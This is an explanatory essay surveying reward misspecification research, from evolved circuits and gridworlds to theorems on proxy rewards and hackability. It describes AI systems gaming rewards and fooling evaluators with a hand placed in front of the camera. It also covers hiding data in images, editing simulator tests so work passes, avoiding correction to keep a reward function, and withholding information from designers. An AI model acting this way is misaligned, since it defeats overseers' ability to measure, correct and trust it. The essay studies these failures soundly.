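The algorithm produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score. But when the researchers connected it to an oscilloscope, which displays a signal as it changes, they saw the frequency jumping around. They found that the circuit was a radio receiver. It used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna to pick up radio waves from nearby laboratory computers, then amplified them. These waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

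Bird and Layzell had assumed that a circuit that output a wave had also generated it, and that a signal that was steady for two milliseconds would stay steady. The starter points made the problem worse by rewarding a circuit that amplified noise.

The assumption about the source of the signal would have been true in an ordinary circuit simulator, because there would have been no radio waves to pick up. It was false in the laboratory because computers unrelated to the experiment were emitting them. To rule this out in advance, a designer would have had to consider everything in the room that gives off a signal. The circuit would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched the computers off.

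### The hand in front of the camera

In its post about the boat, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from circling. This is plausible because a person can see at a glance that a boat isn't racing. But human feedback replaces an assumption about the score with one about what the person can see.

Christiano and colleagues tested this kind of feedback in 2017. A person watched two short video clips of the system's behavior and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from many such choices, so nobody had to write one by hand. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the people judging it saw the scene from only one angle. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

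The judges had assumed that a hand that appeared to be grasping an object really was. From one fixed angle, it is hard to tell whether two things are touching or one is in front of the other. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This fixed the one trick they knew about, but they warned that, in general, a system trained this way may learn to fool its evaluators.

Researchers have also assumed that an image that looks like a map contains no more information than a map. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a system to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. Part of the score depended on how closely the final photograph matched the original, which was meant to make the system learn which patches of color stood for buildings or roads. But the system encoded the details of the photograph in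 the map, as a pattern too faint for people to notice. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain gray.

### Can the system change its own reward?

Apart from the robot hand, which influenced the judgments that trained its reward function, these systems did not change theirs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a mainly theoretical paper, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) consider what could happen if a system could change its own. A reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, so a capable enough system might find a way to edit it.

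They write that users assume, knowingly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and hope that the reward function in use will then match the one they intended. One such condition is that the system doesn't edit the program or interfere with the feedback that trains it. A system tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

Everitt and colleagues analyze the problem with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can influence what. A system can gain by influencing something only if the arrows lead from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. In the intended case, the system's action changes the world, and that change determines the reward. But if the system can also influence its reward function, a second path runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. Reward gained through this second path doesn't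 help the user, who benefits only from what happens in the world.

We can prove that a system has no reason to tamper if the relevant path is missing from its diagram. Finding that path doesn't prove that the system has a reason, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward at each step is

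R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + k × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and k can each be 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are d = 1 and k = −1. By mistake, the game starts with a reward for rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. But each number also has its own square on the grid, and the agent can switch the number by standing on that square.

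An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both numbers to 1 and then collects everything. If the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, it can earn 3 points per step this way, compared with at most 1 under the intended settings.

The agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the image. Everitt and colleagues don't count every change in what the camera shows as tampering. For example, the agent can turn its head, because the designer expected the view to change in that way. By this standard I would call the robot hand a borderline case, because the camera was working normally and the hand was only in a misleading position.

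One proposed solution is for the agent to judge its future plans by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by giving itself a more generous function for later, because it doesn't use the later function to evaluate the plan. However, if the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behavior, it has a reason to protect its current one. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

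Even this solution relies on assumptions of its own, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might gain by changing it to make itself look more cooperative. Everitt and colleagues admit that such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful modeling, and that in many situations they may not fully hold.

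Everitt and colleagues mention experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains, and became so addicted that they forgot to eat. They also mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score, though they did not observe this. In the 2021 version of their paper, which predates today's coding agents, they judged that the reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

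### What if the goal stops making sense?

A goal can also fail without any tampering. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

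His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, assuming that "atom" will always refer to something. Then the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The goal hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer work out which states of the world would satisfy it.

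A goal about the world may stop making sense when the agent learns more. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid this problem, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, any signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

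Everitt and colleagues run into the same difficulty with one of their solutions to input tampering, which bases the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its camera images. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and records this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order would then encourage the opposite behavior, even though the world had not changed.

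De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one, and he tried this on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

His program searched for the best way to match the new model's five positions to the old model's four. To test a match, it took a position in the new model, translated it into the old one, predicted the result of a move there and translated the result back. The closer this came to the new model's prediction, the better the match. It did the same in the other direction and compared what the agent would sense in each model. The best match after ten runs paired the two right-hand ends with each other,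 so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. The middle position of the new corridor had no counterpart in the old one, and the program divided it almost equally between the two old middle positions.

This demonstrates a possible repair, but no learning system went through a crisis, because de Blanc wrote both models by hand and decided when to switch between them. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it applies only to a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. The right answer was also obvious in the corridor example, whereas for temperature and quantum physics someone would first have to say what counts as a good translation.

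## Why can't a designer list every assumption?

Many of these exploits look easy to prevent in hindsight. Popov and colleagues could have specified that the brick had to be the right way up, and Sims could have specified that falling over didn't count as traveling. Logicians, economists and information theorists have each offered a reason why designers don't write down every assumption before training starts, and the reasons differ in how much they rule out.

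### The rowboat and the bridge

From around 1960, some AI researchers tried to give machines common sense by writing facts as sentences of logic, from which a program could deduce what to do. They immediately met an obstacle that John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, calls the *qualification problem*. Suppose we want to state the conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone could still think of another.

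McCarthy also uses a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines someone who suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When we object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If we give up and tell him the answer, he complains that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

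The leak and the sea monster concern how the world behaves, while the bridge and the helicopter concern which options exist. For a reward designer, the bridge is a greater risk than the leak. Suppose the reward is 1 point for each person who reaches the far bank. A leak lowers the score, so the designer will probably notice it, but crossing by the bridge earns all 6 points, and the score won't show that anything is wrong.

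Assigning each possibility a probability and ignoring the unlikely ones doesn't solve the problem, because a designer can't assign a probability to an exploit she hasn't thought of. McCarthy makes the same point about the puzzle, which people normally solve without considering sea monsters at all.

A designer can finish the list in some cases. Amarel, another AI researcher, represented the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 3, 3, 1 and ends at 0, 0, 0, and no combination of the numbers stands for a bridge. Chess is also limited to what its rules define, which is why Van Roy can write down an exact reward for it.

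A simulator is closed too, since its code determines everything that can happen. But the code may not match the physics the designer had in mind. The soft robots in Cheney and colleagues' simulator exploited such a mismatch to draw energy from the floor. A designer can list everything that matters in a simulator only if she knows what its code does.

### What the logicians solved

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the *frame problem*, in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with two rules: painting an object a certain color makes it that color, and moving an object to a certain place puts it in that place. Suppose we paint an object blue and then move it to the garden. We can't deduce from these rules that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color.

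We could add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its color, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of these statements is close to the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. A robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need almost 10,000 of them.

Logicians wanted to replace the separate statements of what each action leaves unchanged with one rule of thumb, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. They therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion.

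With McCarthy's circumscription, for example, we assume that the only things with a given property are those that the known facts require to have it. If we know that A, B and C are blocks, we conclude that nothing else is a block. If we then learn that D is also a block, we can no longer draw that conclusion. Similarly, we can say that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and assume that nothing does unless the facts imply an obstacle.

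McCarthy (2001), in *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles*, uses circumscription to show that a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow will get the traveler there. When McCarthy adds the fact that the traveler has lost his ticket, the plan can no longer be shown to work. McCarthy did not have to change the earlier facts or list lost tickets in advance as a possible obstacle.

McCarthy (1985) considered the frame problem, in this narrow sense, essentially solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved," after much trouble with examples where the new logics gave strange answers. So a machine doesn't need a complete list of conditions to make a sensible plan.

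This is of limited help to a reward designer, because a default assumption is still a guess. McCarthy notes that the absence of a bridge is a convention in a puzzle, but someone standing beside a real river could only treat it as a hypothesis. Cully and colleagues made a similar guess when they assumed that a six-legged robot could not walk with its feet off the ground.

The guess is also harder to correct when the error helps a system get reward. The traveler will find out about his ticket by the time he reaches the airport, but a system that finds a bridge receives its reward as usual, so the designer may never learn that her assumption was false.

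The designer's problem also differs from the logicians' because the logicians' rule of thumb is only about what will happen. A robot can use it to predict that a vase will stay upright if nothing touches it, but the rule gives the robot no reason to avoid touching the vase.

Philosophers have since used "frame problem" for the wider question of how anyone works out what is relevant. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no limit, in advance, on what might turn out to be relevant. Bird and Layzell had no obvious reason to think about the computers in neighboring laboratories when they set out to evolve an oscillator.

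This wider problem is still open, but it mostly affects systems that store knowledge as a list of sentences. Some philosophers think it also affects neural networks, while others think a different kind of system could avoid it. I think the argument from logic is a good reason not to expect designers to write down their assumptions one by one, but it doesn't show that a system could never learn them.

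### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would state what a worker receives for every action in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long recognized that people can rarely write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions. The buyer and seller presumably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

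Some gaps in contracts and reward functions exist because nobody thought of the situation, but people leave others on purpose. Drafting another clause takes time and may not be worth it. A court may have no way to check whether a condition was met, just as a designer may not know how to reward a self-driving car for being considerate to other drivers. People may also prefer to settle a question later, when they know more. So even a designer who could think of every assumption might reasonably leave some out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call mistakes in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

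"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the difference between rewards and contracts with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot earns a reward for moving boxes and nothing for sparing vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

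She does so because courts and customs add implied terms to the written contract, and she can predict roughly what they are. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel guilty. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in the robot's reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's customs into the reward function would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment that patients need urgently, nobody would care if it broke a vase on the way. But the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it would make them worse. The robot would have to predict, as people do, which actions a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against those actions.

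Courts and shared norms make gaps in a contract less dangerous, but they don't close them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing. Similarly, teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend too much time on test preparation. The mechanics and teachers presumably knew that other people would disapprove.

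The contrast with machines has also weakened since 2018. A box-moving robot that learns only from its reward has no information about what people think of broken vases. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing and can usually predict that the vase's owner would be annoyed. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask for a system that both predicts this annoyance and gives it enough weight when the reward favors the shorter path.

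When a gap can't be filled, economists also suggest rewarding people less strongly for what can be measured. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary so that they have no reason to neglect creative problem-solving, which is hard to test. Similarly, a designer who can't reliably reward a car for considerate driving might reduce its reward for speed.

### How much information would a safe reward need?

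*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward function must contain.

An *outcome* in this theory is a complete history of what the agent observes. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the history would include every request, log and test result. The true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about r\*, such as a set of human choices, which the agent uses to build the proxy r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and maximizes the expected value of r̂.

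*Mutual information*, written I(r\*; r̂), measures how much information the proxy contains about the true reward, in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the message has a fixed length, it must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood its environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. We write p for the highest attainability of any outcome.

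The *safety threshold* V† is the expected true reward below which the result counts as a catastrophe. It lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the highest average true reward a policy can achieve when chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.

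The lower baseline comes from a very capable agent with an arbitrary reward. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize or want. The baseline, b, is the expected true reward when such an agent is given the best reward function anyone could choose without information, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward. According to the paper, b should be close to 0 and the upper baseline should be well above it.

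Theorem 1 applies if the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and if they are also independent of what is attainable. An agent whose expected true reward is at least V† must then have a proxy with

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

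The paper explains the result with a toy case, to which we can add some numbers. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and only 1 in 100 is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, but the agent will find out and choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

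If the proxy contains no information, the agent's choice has a 1 in 100 chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 1 in 2 takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, of information. The designer has to provide this for each of the million groups, because any of them might be the attainable one and information about one group reveals nothing about another. The paper compares this to a contingency plan that lists a safe alternative for each case where the earlier choices turn out to be impossible.

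### Is that a lot?

We can work out the same case from the theorem, with a threshold of 0.5, a baseline b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million:

D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Dividing by one millionth gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. This is about the size of a plain text file of 50,000 words, and developers train large language models on trillions of words. Collecting the information would be harder if the designer relied on people to compare pairs of video clips. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so she would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could still afford.

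The table shows what happens when the numbers become more extreme, with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Attainability p | Bound if b is 0.01 | Bound if b is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 1 in a quintillion (10¹⁸) | 300,000 terabytes | 1.1 million terabytes |

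Lowering the baseline b changes the bound little, because b enters the formula through a logarithm, but making the outcomes a thousand times harder to attain raises the bound a thousandfold. Ten trillion words of text take up about 60 terabytes. The bound passes that figure at an attainability between one in a hundred trillion and one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Only part of that text relates to the designer's wishes.

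Such low numbers are easy to reach because an outcome is a complete history. Suppose the history includes the results of 40 coin flips that the agent can't influence. Then no agent could bring about a particular history with a probability above 1 in 2⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. The logs of a real software system contain far more than 40 unpredictable details.

The paper gives a much larger figure for its software agent, estimating that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on finding a safe outcome, not on describing one in full. If one outcome in a billion is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 30 bits, however long its description is. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if b were about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

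The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so it doesn't allow for short rules that exclude many unsafe outcomes at once. For example, safe outcomes could be as rare as such a tiny baseline implies if the possible outcomes include every string of characters that might appear in a log, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish. But a designer could exclude most of the unsafe ones with a short rule against gibberish.

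### What if similar outcomes have similar values?

The coin flips show how much depends on this assumption. The designer probably doesn't care how the coins land, but Theorem 1 treats the trillion or so possible sequences as different outcomes with unrelated values, so she would have to provide information about each one separately.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting the outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. If the coin flips don't matter, histories that differ only in the flips can go into the same group, so the flips no longer make the bound larger.

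The paper nevertheless argues that generalization of this kind probably wouldn't help much. It considers the case where the environment has no randomness, so each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound is the same as before.

But this is an extreme case. At the opposite extreme, a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The agent needs only one, and the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. If no group is easier to attain than this one, the bound from our example falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7 bits.

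Real environments are presumably somewhere in between. The paper assumes that the histories in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This fails in the coin example, because the coins can land in only one way. It is more plausible in other cases. If a robot can't climb stairs, for example, all the outcomes in which it gets upstairs are out of reach. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to future work, and I don't think we can say whether the bound is prohibitive until someone provides one.

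The theorems show that a designer who doesn't list every assumption is relying on her proxy to put outcomes into the right groups. Popov and colleagues' early reward failed to do this because it put an upside-down brick in the same group as a lifted one.

### Could human writing supply the missing bits?

Theorem 1 also assumes that an agent learns nothing about what people value by learning what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody wants it to stay intact. But the agent in the theorem maximizes a fixed proxy, so it couldn't act on this clue even if it understood it.

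Human writing is a more promising source of information. The bound doesn't depend on who supplied the bits or why. If a designer builds her proxy on a language model, the proxy can use what the model has learned from text as well as her instructions.

Van Roy describes a method along these lines called Constitutional AI. People write down principles, and an AI system gives feedback based on how well behavior follows them. Two thousand words of principles take up about 100,000 bits as plain text, far fewer than the 2.3 million in our example. But a word such as "harmful" can convey more to a model that has already learned how people use it.

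*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says that its results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce, including those based on human feedback and constitutions. That seems right in that neither method gets around the bound, but they might still meet it. In our example, a language model's training text could supply the 2.3 million bits even if only a tiny fraction of a percent of its information were relevant.

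However, the bound is a minimum, and a proxy can contain plenty of information and still be unsafe. Van Roy describes another experiment by Christiano and colleagues, who again learned the reward from people's choices between clips. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Van Roy explains that people's choices often depend on what they expect to happen next. They presumably preferred clips in which the player climbed because climbing leads to the key, but the learning method treated being high on the ladder as valuable in itself. The error was in how the choices were interpreted, so interpreting more of them the same way might not have helped.

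Human writing is a good guide to situations that people have experienced or imagined, such as broken vases, but it is probably a worse guide to a simulator error that nobody has thought of. It may still contain the general principle that a robot shouldn't get its energy from a bug.

### Stopping before the maximum

The agent in Theorems 1 and 2 finds the policy with the very highest proxy reward. Theorem 3 considers one that makes only limited use of its proxy. It starts from the best policies that are available without any information, and chooses among them at random. It then shifts the probabilities towards the policies with higher expected proxy rewards f̂:

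new probability of a policy ∝ old probability × e^(λf̂).

The number λ controls how hard the agent optimizes. At λ = 0, the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows, the agent increasingly favors whichever of its initial policies scores highest on the proxy.

According to Theorem 3, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better on average than it would with no information. The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law, because the right amount of optimization is neither zero nor the maximum.

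The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise plus a small multiple η of the true reward. On average, the noise favors good and bad policies equally, while the true reward favors good ones, so a slight shift towards policies with high proxy rewards raises the average true value. For small λ, the gain is approximately λη times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If half of those policies are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With λ and η both at 0.1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.5001.

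That gain is very small, and the theorem guarantees only that it is above zero. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a suitable λ for the designer's own proxy. Still, the result supports the economists' advice about teachers and cars. An incomplete reward can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard, so a designer doesn't need to list every assumption to get some benefit. However, a restrained agent may also miss the best legitimate solutions.

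According to the paper, a designer can usually patch a reward to exclude a particular failure once she knows about it. Its hypothetical example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits to prevent these shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid both tricks, but according to the paper there are too many other possible failures to find and exclude them all in advance.

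The designer doesn't have to do everything in advance, though. All three theorems concern a proxy she fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The paper suggests that she could instead keep correcting the proxy while she watches the agent work, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Van Roy makes the same point with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage.

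People do something similar when they sign a contract they expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out a risk in doing this with a powerful AI system. If the system predicts that its designer may rewrite its reward function, it may withhold information from her to keep its current one.

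## Does greater capability make unstated assumptions easier to exploit?

An unstated assumption does no harm until a system finds a way to gain by breaking it. The assumption that a robot stays above ground, for example, is safe until the robot can dig. *Capability* here means the range of policies a system can find and carry out, and how well it predicts their results. Some of a designer's assumptions hold only because her system isn't capable enough to break them, and these may fail when she trains a more capable system on the same reward.

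### Four ways to move forward

Suppose a simulated robot earns one point for every meter it travels. Its designer also privately grades each way of moving, from 0 to 10, on how useful it would be in a real walking robot. The robot discovers four ways of moving, one after another, and always uses whichever earns the most points. All the numbers are invented.

| Policies within reach | Policy the robot uses | Proxy reward | True value |
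|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Shuffle | 3 | 3 |
| Shuffle, walk | Walk | 10 | 9 |
| Shuffle, walk, somersault | Somersault | 14 | 2 |
| Shuffle, walk, somersault, simulator glitch | Simulator glitch | 400 | 0 |

The proxy reward can't fall as the list of policies grows. The old policies are still available, so the robot switches to a new one only if it earns more. In symbols, if a set of policies Π is part of a larger set Π′, then

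max r̂ over Π′ ≥ max r̂ over Π.

A new skill can lower the true value, because the robot doesn't use that value to choose its actions. The true value rose when the robot learned to walk and fell when it learned to somersault.

More capability could also help. If the robot learned to run 20 meters before it found the glitch, it would stop somersaulting. But no legitimate gait could match the glitch, because leg strength limits how far the robot can run and has no effect on an error in the physics engine.

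In practice, training often settles on a mediocre policy, which can hide a problem for a long time. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of the half-cheetah, a simulated runner. Many researchers had worked with it before Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that it could cartwheel. The cartwheeling robot outperformed earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator.

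### Fifty assumptions

A reward usually rests on many assumptions, and a system needs to break only one. Suppose there are 50, and the system has a probability q of being able to gain by breaking any given one. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that it can exploit at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

This comes to about 39 percent when q is 1 percent and about 92 percent when q is 5 percent. A modest rise in capability could therefore make a reward that probably works very likely to fail.

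Treating the assumptions as independent is a simplification. One simulator bug might break several at once, and a designer who overlooked one fact about friction may have overlooked others. If all 50 assumptions always held or failed together, the probability of at least one failure would be only 1 percent or 5 percent, but any failure would break all of them. The expected number of exploitable assumptions is 0.5 or 2.5, respectively, whether or not they are independent.

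### What happens to things the reward leaves out?

A system can also do harm without a glitch or a trick. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Her robot's proxy reward includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

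Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

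The table adds some invented numbers and is based on three assumptions: the system raises revenue and engagement equally, diversity and well-being fall equally, and none of the four can go below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

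A system too weak to find anything past the second row would have given the designers the best possible result. A stronger one continues to the last row, where it gains 0.14 points of proxy reward but loses 1.86 points of true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward, so it would not have settled.

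The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which full optimization leaves the person below any level of value we name, whichever J attributes she chose to reward and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first is that the possible states above any given level of true value form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

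Compactness is plausible when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The conclusion also depends on the attributes competing for resources. A walking robot's designer may care about the color of its paint, but changing the color wouldn't make the robot faster.

In this model, capability affects both how close the robot gets to the maximum of its proxy and how low the missing attributes can go. A recommender that neglects a community does limited damage, but one that learned to set its members against each other could push their well-being much lower.

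The robot's speed also matters in this model. Suppose the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes she then cares about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that she keeps gaining if she cares about some attributes more than others, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot can waste resources, the best result she can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

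### When is a proxy safe to maximize?

The recommender's proxy was safe for a while and then harmful. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy could never mislead at all. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

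J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy then ranks π above π′, although π′ has the higher true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Adding policies to the set can make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, but it can't make a hackable pair unhackable, because the two misranked policies remain in the set.

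Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. A change that raises its score may leave the kitchen dirty, but it also adds at least one other clean room, so the owner is never worse off.

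That holds for the eight policies in which the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Now let it clean rooms with some probability, and compare two policies:

- It always cleans the attic and nothing else. The proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 1.
- It always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time. The proxy reward is 0.5 and the true reward is 1.5.

The proxy prefers the attic, so the same two rewards have become hackable.

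Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight variation of it. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, is one example. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A useful, unhackable proxy must therefore rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

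The reason is that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some slight change in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because that set also allows slight changes to the frequencies in every direction.

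For finite sets of policies, however, Theorem 2 guarantees that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value. This covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, meaning those that always choose the same action in the same state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed, excluding sets whose policies differ from each other in only one respect. Although such a proxy exists, the designer may not have chosen it.

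Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability, as defined in these results, is "far from a guarantee of hacking," and they call their definition arguably too strict. The definition counts a reversal even if the difference in true value is tiny. It also counts policies that a system would be very unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

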